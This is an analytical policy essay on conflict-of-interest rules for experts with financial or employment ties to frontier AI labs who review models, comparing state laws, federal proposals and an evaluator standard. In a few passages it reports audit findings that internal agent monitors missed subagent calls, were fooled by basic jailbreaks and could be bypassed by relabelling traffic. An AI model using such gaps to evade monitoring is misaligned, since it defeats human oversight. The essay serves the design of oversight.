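# Cooling-off periods, divestment and blind trusts for AI experts with lab ties

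## Why qualified experts have ties to AI labs, and what the legal tools are

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The few companies that build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are known as labs. For most of the technology's history, the labs alone have decided whether a new model was safe enough to release. Legislators have begun to change that by bringing independent experts into the review. A safety committee is a body charged by statute with reviewing frontier models, and in some designs it can block a release.

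A safety committee needs members who understand a model well enough to judge it and who have nothing to gain from the result. Under an Illinois law of July 2026, as summarised in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), large frontier developers must from 2028 undergo a yearly audit by people who are both "competent" and "financially independent" of the companies. These requirements are hard to meet together because people mostly learn how frontier models behave by working at a lab or close to one, and labs pay much of their staff's wages in shares. Many of the people best able to do the job therefore have a lab tie, meaning a financial, employment or family link to a company that develops frontier AI.

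Assessing AI labs takes fairly specific expertise. In a pilot assessment inside Anthropic, the nonprofit evaluator METR examined how the company monitors its own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the monitoring missed every call an agent made to a subordinate agent, and that basic jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules) reliably fooled the monitors. A reviewer who had never seen such a system from the inside would be unlikely to know to check for the missed calls.

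### Three places to put the reviewers

A statute can require a lab to set up an internal safety committee. The members may be employees or outsiders, but the company will normally supply their information, offices and pay. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) consider a lab's internal audit team too dependent on its employer to give credible assurance on its own. A law that requires an internal committee therefore has to make its members independent through their terms of appointment.

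A public body, such as the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), can do the review instead. In spring 2026 the Trump administration announced that it planned to have CAISI test frontier models before release. Data & Society responded with *Our Statement on the White House's New Approach to AI Oversight* (2026).

The remaining option is a licensed outside evaluator. Legislators and policy groups use the term "independent verification organisation" for a private group of experts that the state licenses to check whether an AI system meets stated safety criteria. California enacted the first American framework for designating these organisations in September 2026. In the same month, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, who have employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents and may work in its offices, but are employed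 by someone else.

The setting a legislature picks matters a good deal for conflicts of interest, because government ethics law binds only the public body. In the United States, section 208 of the federal criminal code forbids executive-branch employees to work on a particular matter in which they, a spouse or a minor child have a financial interest. The same rule applies if the interest belongs to an organisation with which the employee is negotiating for a job. States have their own codes for their officials. Members of a committee inside Anthropic and analysts at a licensed evaluator hold no public office, so a statute must specify which of their ties count, what they have to do about them, and who checks. Otherwise, only any employer policy or professional standard applies to them.

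### Why the pool is small

Most of the knowledge needed for a review is inside the labs. Kalkar and colleagues point out that labs hold the data, the logs and the deeper forms of model access. Some of the skill is never written down and is learned on the job. Charnock and colleagues' examples of this tacit knowledge include how engineers approach security problems and how they understand the weaknesses of existing systems.

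Kalkar and colleagues concluded in a November 2026 paper that few people are qualified to evaluate AI systems, and that this group "overlaps heavily" with the labs' employees and the outside evaluators the labs hire. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that many frontier AI experts hold equity in frontier AI companies. They argued that excluding all of these experts could leave too few auditors, while including them without safeguards would create obvious conflicts of interest.

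This evidence is expert testimony, and none of these papers counts the qualified people. For the overlap, Kalkar and colleagues cite *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a discussion paper on the emerging profession of AI assurance, and add no measurement of their own. Charnock and colleagues also describe the number of qualified organisations as relatively small, but they take this from Brundage and colleagues, so it isn't independent confirmation. Several of the people making the claim work for evaluation groups, so they know the labour market at first hand but also have an interest in how the law defines a qualified person. The claim is probably right, but a legislator can't use it to estimate whether a strict rule would leave two hundred candidates or twenty.

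Company figures are more reliable, though they cover all staff. Anthropic grew from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, which carries a Reuters report on the company's stock market filing. Most of those employees could not assess a frontier model, but the growth shows where the field has been hiring. The company gave stock to administrative staff as well as researchers, so almost anyone who has worked there recently has owned part of it.

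### How lab pay works

A lab usually offers a salary and a grant of equity. The equity may be stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a price set at the time of the grant, or restricted stock units, which are promises to hand over shares later. The employee earns either kind by staying at the company. Equity she already owns is called vested, and she loses any unvested equity if she leaves before a set date. At American technology companies, vesting usually takes four years, and often nothing vests in the first twelve months.

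Suppose an engineer with a four-year grant resigns after 21 months to join a safety committee. If the grant vests evenly, she keeps 44 per cent of it and forfeits the rest. Her case is fairly typical, since based on the headcounts above, more than four in five of Anthropic's staff in September 2026 had been there for 21 months or less.

Holders of Anthropic options had $119 billion of paper gains at the end of September, according to The Business Times's report on the filing. About $73 billion of that had vested, and the remaining $46 billion or so depended on employees staying at the company. Anthropic also had $23.7 billion of stock-unit expense still to recognise in June, over an average of about 2.1 years, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*.

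Estimates of individual holdings are much weaker, because Anthropic disclosed only totals. The share marketplace Hill estimates that 96 per cent of staff hold more than $1 million in equity, according to CNN, as cited in Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*. The research firm Sacra estimates that roughly 2,800 current and former employees hold at least $1 million, counting only vested equity. Both figures come from models, and Reuters could not verify either firm's estimates. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, attributes a combined $232 billion to the workforce but does not give a method, so the totals in the filing are the better guide.

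There is no open market for a private lab's stock, so staff who want to sell mostly wait for a tender offer, an organised sale in which holders may sell some of their shares to approved buyers. Anthropic completed one in April 2026, worth about $4.66 billion, at $25.91 a share. Anyone who sold then received less than a third of the price at which the company went public seven months later.

OpenAI is still private. It has filed confidentially for a listing, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, has ruled out listing in 2026. Its British subsidiary had 110 employees in 2025 and booked £168 million of share-based pay for them, according to company accounts cited in *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var*, a report by the Swedish outlet Dagens PS. That is an accounting cost, not cash paid to staff, but it averages about £1.5 million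 per employee, roughly two-thirds of total pay. In practice, staff can cash in those shares only at occasional organised sales, such as one in October 2025, when current and former employees reportedly sold about $6.6 billion worth.

A stock market listing lets insiders sell their shares only gradually. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, at an offer price of $83, but insiders remain under a lock-up, a period after a listing when they may not sell. Lock-ups usually last three to six months, according to Mint. Anthropic's is staggered. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings on the first day and may sell up to another 35 per cent after the company's 2026 annual results. The schedule in Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, which also covers founders and outside investors, continues past the results for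 the second quarter of 2027.

After the early selling windows, most employees will have to sell through plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. American securities rules require at least 30 days between adopting a plan and the first sale, and Anthropic is extending this to 60 for many of its staff, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. Most importantly for safety committees, the staged lock-up also applies to former employees, so resigning from the lab does not release their shares.

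### What each tie could do to judgement

Vested shares are the clearest example of a conflict of interest. If a committee delays a release and the price drops, a member who owns the stock and voted for the delay loses money. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day, and MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that they closed at $88.30 on the second. A member with $10 million of stock would have lost about $900,000 in that one day, even with no committee vote. Shares in a competing lab create the opposite incentive, since the holder may profit when the committee delays a rival's model. A rule that covers only equity in the company under review doesn't address this second conflict.

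Options can lose proportionately more value than shares when the share price falls. The difference is slight for early Anthropic staff, whose average exercise price was $2.91, because at a share price of $83 an option is worth nearly as much as a share. But for a recent hire whose exercise price is close to the market price, a moderate fall can wipe out the immediate gain from exercising, so bad news about a model costs that person proportionately more.

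Unvested grants give a lab leverage over its employees, because the remaining instalments arrive only if they keep their jobs. A committee member still on a lab's payroll would know this each time she voted against a release. A candidate who had to resign from the lab before taking the post would forfeit those instalments, which may keep her from applying.

Recent employment at a lab can bias an expert even without a financial stake. A former engineer may be reviewing her own design, or the work of a close friend. Kalkar and colleagues cite researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology who see "much cultural or social entanglement" between current evaluators and lab employees, with shared networks and similar schools of thought about which risks matter. Selling every share would not remove these influences. Some people also leave angry, so the bias can work against the lab.

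Experts can also be influenced by the hope of a job that a lab hasn't offered yet. Brundage and colleagues warn that even when a fee doesn't depend on the findings, an auditor may suspect that future work or continued access does. The same applies to someone on a public salary who can see what OpenAI pays in London. This hope is probably the hardest tie to police, because it leaves no trace, unlike an offer or a negotiation, and a disclosure form can't elicit a useful answer about it.

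A rule that covered only a member's own holdings would be easy to evade, because a spouse's holdings enrich the same household. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a standard under which evaluators step aside if they or an immediate family member hold direct equity in the company they are evaluating. Brundage and colleagues treat a small stake held through a pension or index fund, whether in a listed lab or in a larger company that has invested in one, as an indirect interest that needs its own guidance. Disqualifying people for owning index funds would exclude almost everyone with retirement savings.

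Experts don't have to be corrupt for any of this to apply. Kalkar and colleagues draw on research into forensic science, where even skilled, well-meaning examiners need safeguards because bias can shape what they notice and which evidence they follow up without their knowing it. They conclude that the rules should treat bias as foreseeable and manage it.

### The legal tools

A cooling-off period is a required gap between working for a lab and overseeing one. An entry cooling-off period applies to people coming from a lab, and addresses old loyalties and the risk of judging one's own work. An exit cooling-off period applies to people leaving an oversight post, and makes a future job at the lab less tempting by delaying it. American law already has exit rules in related fields. Charnock and colleagues note that there is a one-year bar on senior bank examiners accepting pay from a bank they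 examined, and on senior audit staff taking top financial roles at a client.

Divestment means selling or otherwise giving up a financial interest as a condition of holding a post. It works for shares and exercisable options if there is a buyer and any lock-up permits a sale. Brundage and colleagues note that former employees of private labs find it difficult to divest at short notice.

In a blind trust, the owner keeps the wealth but hands control to an independent trustee, who manages the assets without telling her what they are. Because she knows what she put in, a trust funded with Anthropic stock becomes blind only once the trustee has sold the stock and bought something else.

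Recusal means stepping aside from a particular matter because of a conflict of interest. How much work a member has to give up depends on the setting. At a public body that reviews many labs, a member who owns OpenAI shares can sit out the OpenAI cases and work on some of the others, though she still stands to gain from a rival's setbacks. On a committee inside OpenAI, every case involves the company, so recusal amounts to leaving the committee.

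A waiver is official permission to take part despite a conflict. Under section 208, the official who appointed a federal employee can grant one in writing after finding that the employee's interest is not substantial enough to be likely to affect the integrity of their work. Nobody at a developer or licensed evaluator has a comparable public power unless a statute creates it and names who may use it.

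## What AI laws and evaluator standards say about ties

Illinois, California and Connecticut passed laws on outside AI evaluators in 2026. Their conflict-of-interest rules apply to firms that audit or verify a lab's work, and none of the three laws creates a safety committee with the power to block a release. Illinois also requires large developers to explain how they review risks before deploying a model, but that section of the law has no rule about what shares the internal reviewers may own.

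The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, became law on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Its audit rule covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. From 2028, they must hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the act's rules on safety frameworks and disclosure. The auditor reports on compliance and has no say over whether a model is released.

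California enacted two companion laws on 9 September. AB 1405, whose final wording is in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), sets up a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the AI controls that a company needs to comply with state law. Under SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency will designate independent verification organisations, which no company is required to hire.

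| | Illinois SB 315, section 10(d) | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is equity barred? | Yes, between the auditor and the developer, in both directions | Only if it "would reasonably be expected to impair" independence or objectivity | No fixed bar; the agency considers whether financial relationships affect judgement |
| Is past employment barred? | No | For 12 months, if the person worked on the subject of the audit | No |
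| Is later employment barred? | No | Only while the audit is under way | No |
| Who may waive? | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| What is the competence test? | The auditor has "demonstrated competence" | The audit team has the necessary skills collectively | Staff have "sufficient technical expertise" |

### Illinois regulates the firm more than its staff

Illinois bars developers from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. But the ban applies to "the third party", which is the firm when a firm does the audit. Suppose a firm owns no Anthropic stock but assigns an analyst who has $2 million of it. Her shares would not clearly break the rule. The firm would only have to disclose them, because its report must name everyone who worked on the audit and include their conflicts of interest. If the developer hired her directly, she would be the third party, and her shares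 would disqualify her.

The disclosure also comes after the analyst has finished her work. The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a copy, with redactions for reasons such as trade secrets and cybersecurity. The act does not require anyone to replace the analyst or repeat her work.

The competence test also applies to the firm, which must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier-model safety, but the clause doesn't explicitly require any of them to work on the audit. In May 2026, the Senate Republican leader, John Curran, complained that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from acting as an auditor. According to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, amendments then clarified who could do the job, but a representative of the trade group TechNet made a similar complaint afterwards.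 In the final text, the developer picks the auditor, and section 10(d) does not require any official to approve the choice.

Illinois is stricter about fees. A developer may pay its auditor, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the audit's result. Both California laws also allow reasonable fees, and SB 813 likewise bars fees that depend on the result.

### California relaxed its rules before passing them

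AB 1405 is the only one of the three laws with anything like a cooling-off period. It bars audit firms from assigning to an audit anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held a job at the audited company with material responsibility for, or participation in, the subject of the audit. An engineer who ran Anthropic's agent monitoring and left in March 2029 could not join an audit of that monitoring until March 2030, but a colleague who left the same day after working on something unrelated could join at once.

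Another clause forbids auditors to evaluate their own work, with no time limit. It might bar the engineer from evaluating a system she designed even after March 2030, but this is uncertain because the clause refers to the registered "auditor", which will often be the firm, whereas the 12-month rule refers to individuals. For the same reason, the rule on financial interests clearly covers shares the firm holds, but the agency would have to decide how far it covers shares held by employees.

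The exit rule bars people from seeking, negotiating or accepting a job with a company they are auditing, but they can open talks the day after their part in the audit ends.

Earlier versions were stricter on each of these points. As the California Senate Judiciary Committee described the 2025 bill, an auditor could not take a job with an audited company within 12 months of completing the audit, or audit a company in which it had any financial interest beyond its fee. A later version also barred a company's former employees, whatever their job had been, from auditing it for 12 months after they left. Legislators then dropped the ban on taking jobs with audited companies, limited the ban on former employees to those who had worked on the subject of the audit, and replaced the ban on financial interests with a test of reasonableness. These three changes make it easier for people with lab experience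 to work as auditors.

A reasonableness test allows some of the flexibility of a waiver but, unlike a section 208 waiver, needs no official's approval. The audit firm can decide that a shareholding is harmless, and AB 1405 doesn't require it to put its reasons in writing. If someone complains, the agency may investigate, and it can remove the firm from the register after giving it a chance to fix or contest the problem. AB 1405 gives nobody the power to relax its fixed rules, however. If the best person to examine a lab's monitoring system helped run that system and left the lab 11 months ago, nobody can admit her early.

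AB 1405 treats a licensed accountancy firm as meeting all of its independence and competence standards if the firm follows its own profession's standards, including the code of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. If the agency finds that such a firm has broken the law, it refers the case to the state's accountancy board. A large accountancy firm and a small group of AI researchers could therefore compete for the same audit under different conflict rules.

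SB 813 leaves most of the decisions to the agency, which has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for designation. The agency must at least consider whether an applicant has expert staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free of the assessed company's control. Based on these factors, it could set an equity limit and a cooling-off period, or it could only ask each applicant for a policy. An earlier version would have required the Attorney General to adopt conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers, according to the digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), but the final law has no such requirement.

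When writing the criteria, the agency must take advice from working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Including competitors may stop one lab from shaping the rules to suit itself, but it won't help much on questions where the labs want the same thing, such as how soon an evaluator may come to work for them. SB 813 has no conflict-of-interest rule for the working groups.

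### Connecticut, Ohio and the federal proposals

Connecticut passed a smaller scheme in May 2026 as part of HB 5222. Its Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five organisations for a pilot programme. The Connecticut General Assembly (2026) describes the programme's terms as substantially similar to those of an earlier bill, SB 5. According to BABL AI, a firm that sells AI audits, SB 5 asked applicants for a conflict-of-interest policy and their staff's qualifications. On those terms, applicants propose their own limits on equity and employment, and the department decides whether they are good enough. Companies could use a verification as evidence when someone sues them for injury or property damage, so a lenient policy could affect these lawsuits.

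Ohio's HB 628, introduced in December 2025, would have the state's Attorney General license verifiers. The bill requires an applicant to have "demonstrated its independence from the artificial intelligence industry" and to submit its staff's qualifications, funding sources and policies for staying independent. The licensing clause has no equity threshold or waiting period, so whether industry ties disqualified an applicant would depend almost entirely on how the Attorney General interpreted "independence".

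Ohio's wording is the strictest if read broadly. Illinois covers ties between an auditor and the developer that hires it, while Ohio covers ties to the whole industry, which would include shares in a rival lab. Ohio's wording might also exclude an evaluator that depends on fees from labs. An Attorney General who took that view would have few applicants, so a more lenient reading seems more likely. According to BillTrack50 (2026), systems verified by a licensed organisation would get a rebuttable presumption against liability, meaning that a court would presume the developer not liable unless the other side proved otherwise. The state could revoke the licence of a verifier that failed to stay independent.

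In Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, a discussion draft from June, would make CAISI the main licensing body for organisations that assess frontier models for catastrophic risk. The bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would require licensed organisations to assess large developers every six months and put the Commerce Department in charge of licensing. In their entries on the two proposals, Kalkar and colleagues describe the licensing and assessments but mention no limits on an evaluator's shares, past jobs or later jobs. Because section 208 doesn't apply to private evaluators, Congress would have to write any such limits into the licence.

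Illinois will let a developer follow a designated federal law instead of state law if the federal law requires independent audits on substantially equivalent or stricter terms. A federal law that let auditors invest in the labs they audit would probably not qualify.

### The evaluators' own standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluation organisations, has written a voluntary standard called AEF-1. Its recusal rule, which Kalkar and colleagues endorse, covers direct equity held by evaluators or their immediate family.

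AEF-1 is clearer than any of the state laws about whose financial interests count. Under it, the analyst with $2 million of Anthropic stock could not work on an evaluation of Anthropic, whoever employed her, and neither could her husband. Her colleagues could carry on without her, and she could still evaluate other labs. That works for an organisation with plenty of qualified staff, but less well for a team of three in which only she has seen a lab's monitoring from the inside.

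AEF-1 could still become part of state law. SB 813 requires California's agency to consider existing standards when it writes its criteria, including any that AI auditors have published, and AB 1405 lets the agency adopt further professional standards for registered auditors. The agency must also consider standards published by AI developers, which would compete with AEF-1.

Embedded evaluators raise a harder problem because they may spend months among the people whose work they are checking. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that the Forum has endorsed embedded assessments and outlined minimum conditions for making them credible. The paper also mentions cooling-off periods in evaluators' contracts as a way to protect a developer's trade secrets. A clause written for that purpose would mainly need to keep an evaluator from joining a rival lab, and could still let the host lab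 hire her as soon as she finished.

### Ties the rules leave undefined

The Illinois and California laws don't define a financial interest or set a minimum size for one, so it is unclear how they treat unvested grants. For example, an evaluator's husband might work at Anthropic and have stock units that vest next year. None of the three state laws mentions family members, although AB 1405's reference to any "other interest or relationship" probably covers him. AEF-1 does mention family, but it applies to direct equity, and a stock unit is only a promise of shares, so an evaluator could honestly read the rule either way.

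The Illinois ban and AEF-1's recusal rule each concern only the company under review, so an evaluator with a large holding in OpenAI could audit its rival Anthropic without breaking either. AB 1405 could apply to her, because it covers any interest that might reasonably impair her objectivity, but the agency would have to read it that way.

The treatment of fund holdings is also unclear. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is in most broad stock market funds, so an audit firm that keeps its reserves in one indirectly owns a little of Google. The Illinois act has no exception for such holdings. It defines "affiliate" but doesn't use the term in the audit clause, so it is unclear whether a stake in a parent company counts as a stake in the developer. AEF-1 avoids most of this problem by covering only direct equity, but that would also permit a large stake in a fund that held almost only AI companies.

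Business partnerships may matter more than any of these. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic has partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to create a full-service evaluation practice. If Accenture bid to audit Anthropic in Illinois, someone would have to decide whether its income from the partnership was a financial interest in Anthropic or just payment for services, which the act allows. AB 1405 lists business relationships among the ties that can disqualify an auditor, but the firm would be the first to judge whether its partnership was close enough to count.

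## The case for excluding anyone with a tie

A flat rule would bar anyone who owns equity in a lab or has recently worked at one from reviewing frontier models, and no official could make an exception. Whoever applied the rule would only have to check what a candidate owns and when she last worked at a lab, without guessing how either affects her judgement.

### Who has proposed it

The closest thing to a flat rule for AI is in a model bill from April 2024 by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy and research group in Washington. The bill would create a federal agency, and developers of the riskiest systems would need its permission to train a model and again to deploy it. The blogger thezvi writes in *RTFB* that, under section 4(b), senior officials could not own "any related stocks" or have worked at a frontier lab within the past three years. After leaving the agency, they could not lobby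 for three years and could accept only "reasonable compensation".

Both the Illinois law and AEF-1 allow an OpenAI shareholder to review an Anthropic model. A ban on related stocks would presumably prevent this, but the rule covers only senior posts, so the agency could still hire a recent lab engineer at a lower level.

The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes the center's director, Jason Green-Lowe, who argues that private AI companies "lack the right incentives to address this risk fully". His argument is about companies, but it also applies to an expert who holds a lab's shares, since she gains and loses along with the company.

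The group's next bill, announced the following April, added private reviewers (Center for AI Policy, 2025). Independent auditors would have to confirm a developer's safeguards before a federal office reviewed the audit and decided whether to grant a deployment permit. The announcement doesn't define "independent" or limit what shares the auditors may hold or where they may have worked.

The 2023 framework from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley is vaguer than the Center's first bill, though the senators are sometimes associated with a strict approach. The text from Blumenthal's office proposes an independent body to license advanced AI, with "strong conflict of interest rules to mitigate capture and revolving door concerns". Capture is when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, and the revolving door is the movement of staff between the two. The framework has no equity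 ban or waiting period, so a recusal policy might satisfy it as well as a flat rule would.

The senators later introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. MacKenzie reports in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* that the bill would require developers to submit advanced systems for testing before deployment and have the Department of Energy help gather the evidence. Section 208 covers that department's employees, but it allows waivers. According to *The Frontier Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, the FRONTIER AI Act would leave the conflict rules for verification organisations to an under secretary whom the Commerce Secretary appoints. Supporters of a flat rule would want Congress to write the limits into the statute so that an appointee couldn't loosen them.

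### Bias and disclosure

Excluding everyone with a tie doesn't imply that any of them is dishonest. If bias works without a person's knowledge, as Kalkar and colleagues argue from forensic science, asking a committee member whether her shares affect her judgement is of little use, because she may honestly say no and be wrong. An official deciding whether to grant her a waiver knows even less about how the shares affect her.

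Bias can also affect which questions a reviewer asks. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes criticism of audits at Twitter, Facebook and the hiring-software company HireVue. Critics said the companies concentrated on fairness problems and drew attention away from privacy, misinformation and whether the products worked, which are harder to measure. A committee member with lab shares could likewise judge every test she was given fairly and still never ask for the one that would stop the release.

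These examples come from audits in which the company controlled much of the agenda, so they are better evidence against using a lab's employees than against using an outsider with a few shares. Voting studies from other expert committees test the effect of owning shares more directly. Companies can also pressure employees openly. Raji and colleagues report that Google dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models. Ordinary employees serving on a developer's internal safety committee would face the same problem.

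The usual alternative to exclusion is disclosure, which leaves the public to correct for the bias. Suppose an Illinois audit report discloses that an analyst owns $2 million of stock in the lab she examined. A reader might want to discount her findings but can't know by how much. He also can't repeat her tests, because the lab controls access to the model and the logs, so he can only trust the report or ignore it.

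Many people will hear only the result of a review, not the reviewers' financial ties. Raji and colleagues warn that companies can use even a well-executed audit to hide deeper failures. They cite the facial recognition company Clearview AI, which advertised itself as "100% accurate" across demographic groups under a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union, while facing legal action in several places. A lab could similarly announce that its model had passed review and disclose the reviewers' shareholdings only in an appendix. If the committee controls releases, the model may already be in use by the time anyone reads the appendix.

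### How exceptions spread

Each waiver can look reasonable on its own. The candidate is usually someone the committee badly wants, and turning her down leaves a seat visibly empty. The harm from a biased vote is uncertain and comes later, mostly to other people. The official who grants the waiver may also have to fill the seat. Once one member has kept $1 million of stock, the next candidate with $1 million can reasonably ask for the same treatment.

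If a rule against ties allowed exceptions for the best candidates, an AI committee could quickly be made up mostly of exceptions, because so many qualified people have ties. Suppose 12 equally qualified people apply for five seats, and nine of them have lab ties. A selector who ignored the ties would appoint nearly four tied members on average, and each would need an exception.

The evidence for this argument is fairly thin. California's legislators weakened AB 1405 before it passed, but that doesn't show that officials hand out more and more waivers. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), compared auditing in nine industries. They treat auditors appointed by a public body as potentially very independent, but note that many currently have conflicts of interest, for example because they also do consulting work. So public appointment alone doesn't keep reviewers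 independent, though it isn't clear that waivers are to blame.

A flat rule on staffing will exclude some people who would have judged fairly, because it doesn't allow for case-by-case assessment. Writing about permits, a different part of the model bill, thezvi describes the same trade-off. He argues that giving officials discretion risks "insider favoritism and capture", but that rules with no room for judgement have to be "much more restrictive overall".

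### What a veto does to the stakes

The financial argument is strongest for a committee that can block a release. A member who owns $5 million of shares in the lab under review would lose $100,000 if blocking a model's release cut the share price by 2 per cent.

The more likely her opinion is to change the result, the more this affects her incentives. Her expected cost of opposing the release is $100,000 multiplied by the chance that her opposition causes the refusal. For an adviser with the same shares, the expected cost is $5,000 if the advice raises the chance of refusal by five percentage points.

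For a voting member, the chance depends on the committee's rules. In the examples below, the committee has five members, and the other four decide independently.

| Her role | Chance that her opposition causes the refusal | Expected cost to her |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser with modest influence | 5% | $5,000 |
| Majority vote, each other member 90% likely to approve | 4.9% | $4,860 |
| Majority vote, each other member 50% likely to approve | 37.5% | $37,500 |
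| Any member can block, each other member 90% likely to approve | 65.6% | $65,610 |

Under majority rule, a committee member who owns shares in the lab changes the outcome only when the other four members split evenly. If they are nearly certain to approve the release, her vote is worth no more than the adviser's opinion. Her financial incentive is much stronger when the vote is close, and strongest when any single member can block the release. The case for keeping shareholders off the committee is therefore stronger if the statute gives every member a veto.

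The lab has much more at stake than she does. If the company is worth $500 billion, the same 2 per cent fall destroys $10 billion of value. A friendly member in the deciding seat would be worth a lot to the company, and it could offer her a job or a consultancy later even if she owned no shares. An equity ban doesn't prevent this, which is why the Center's first bill also limited what officials could do after leaving.

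The calculation also makes "no exceptions" harder to defend. Someone with $50,000 of shares would lose only $1,000 from the same refusal, and it seems excessive to turn away a good expert over that. Supporters can answer that nobody knows the price effect in advance. If a lab's whole business depended on the blocked model, the share price could fall by 20 per cent, and the smaller shareholder would lose $10,000. That is still a modest sum for many AI experts, so I expect the case for excluding people with small holdings to rest more on the simplicity of the rule than on the size of the loss.

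### A board that limits insiders

The United States already has an oversight board that by law keeps insiders in the minority. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to regulate the firms that audit listed companies. Section 101 gives the board five members, exactly two of whom must be, or have been, certified public accountants. If one of those two chairs the board, she must not have practiced as an accountant for at least five years before her appointment.

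Members work full time and may not hold another job. They can't share in an accounting firm's profits or take payments from one, except for fixed retirement payments under standard arrangements. The rule is less strict than a flat ban because it guarantees insiders two seats and lets them keep their pensions. A safety committee on the same model would have two members with a professional background in frontier AI and three without one.

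The act requires all five members to understand what financial disclosures are for and what auditors must do when they report on them, but the three lay members don't need to have carried out an audit. They can learn the technical side from the two accountants and from the professional staff, whom the board can pay at rates comparable to the private sector. This arrangement depends on experts being able to explain a technical dispute well enough for an intelligent outsider to decide it.

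That assumption is safer in accounting than in frontier AI. Auditors work to detailed written standards, and the PCAOB mostly inspects completed audits. A safety committee would have fewer settled standards and might have only weeks to decide whether a model could be released, so its lay members would depend more on whoever briefed them.

### Whether staff can replace expert members

The main objection to a flat rule is that it would cost the committee too much competence. Even thezvi, who worries about the revolving door, worries that the Center's rule is "too harsh". A strict rule could leave seats empty or filled by people who don't know what to look for.

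Independent public bodies sometimes miss problems. Raji and colleagues report that the US government's standards institute regularly tested facial recognition systems but didn't measure differences between demographic groups until 2019, after an outside audit called Gender Shades had exposed the problem. The institute then found that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. The example supports both sides, because the institute's independence didn't make its tests adequate, but outsiders exposed the gap. However, Gender Shades tested finished products, and checking a lab's internal monitoring takes access and experience that outsiders rarely have.

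Supporters of exclusion reply that the people who vote don't need to do the technical work. Stein and colleagues divide an audit into three stages: developing the methods, collecting the evidence and judging it. In their case study of cybersecurity at nuclear plants, public bodies and the companies' own staff both collect evidence, but only the public bodies judge it. A safety committee could similarly have former lab engineers run the tests, the lab's current staff appear as witnesses, and members without ties vote.

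This would take a large staff. Stein and colleagues estimate that public bodies in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the European Union may need hundreds of employees to audit advanced AI, though they call their figures rough approximations. They describe how industries divide the work but don't directly measure which arrangements are effective, so the nuclear example shows that the split is possible but not that it works better. According to thezvi, the Center's first bill let the agency hire faster and pay 150 per cent of base pay for many posts, which he thought necessary to staff it well.

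The reply works best for a public body, which can have its own budget and employees. A committee inside a developer would get its briefings from the company's staff unless the statute gave it staff of its own, so its untied members could depend on the people with the strongest ties. At a licensed evaluator, the same small team often runs the tests and writes the conclusions, so a flat rule would exclude engineers with ties from the technical work as well as from the final judgement.

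Even at a public body, the statute has to specify whether the rule covers staff. If it does, the agency has to hire its engineers from the same small pool. If it doesn't, people with lab ties will help decide which tests to run and which results the members see. The committee could reduce that risk by hearing from engineers who had worked at different labs and ordering further tests when they disagreed, but the members would still need someone to tell them when a test was missing.

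## The case for admitting tied experts under limits

If a committee needs someone to tell it when a test is missing, it could give that person a seat. Supporters of admitting experts with lab ties accept that shares and old loyalties can bias a reviewer. They think rules can contain that bias by limiting what the reviewer owns or which decisions she takes part in, but can't supply expertise the committee lacks.

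METR's pilot at Anthropic shows the kind of knowledge they mean. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, one of the company's monitors covered only traffic that its software labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Changing one setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that it bypassed the monitoring. METR wrote that some of the weaknesses it found would have been "highly non-obvious" without specific technical knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

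An engineer who had worked on that infrastructure would start with this knowledge. But METR's evaluator came from outside the company and found the flaws in three weeks, so good access can partly make up for a lack of inside experience. The pilot is better evidence for giving reviewers time and access than for giving former employees a vote. Former employees become more useful when a committee has only a few days to review each model.

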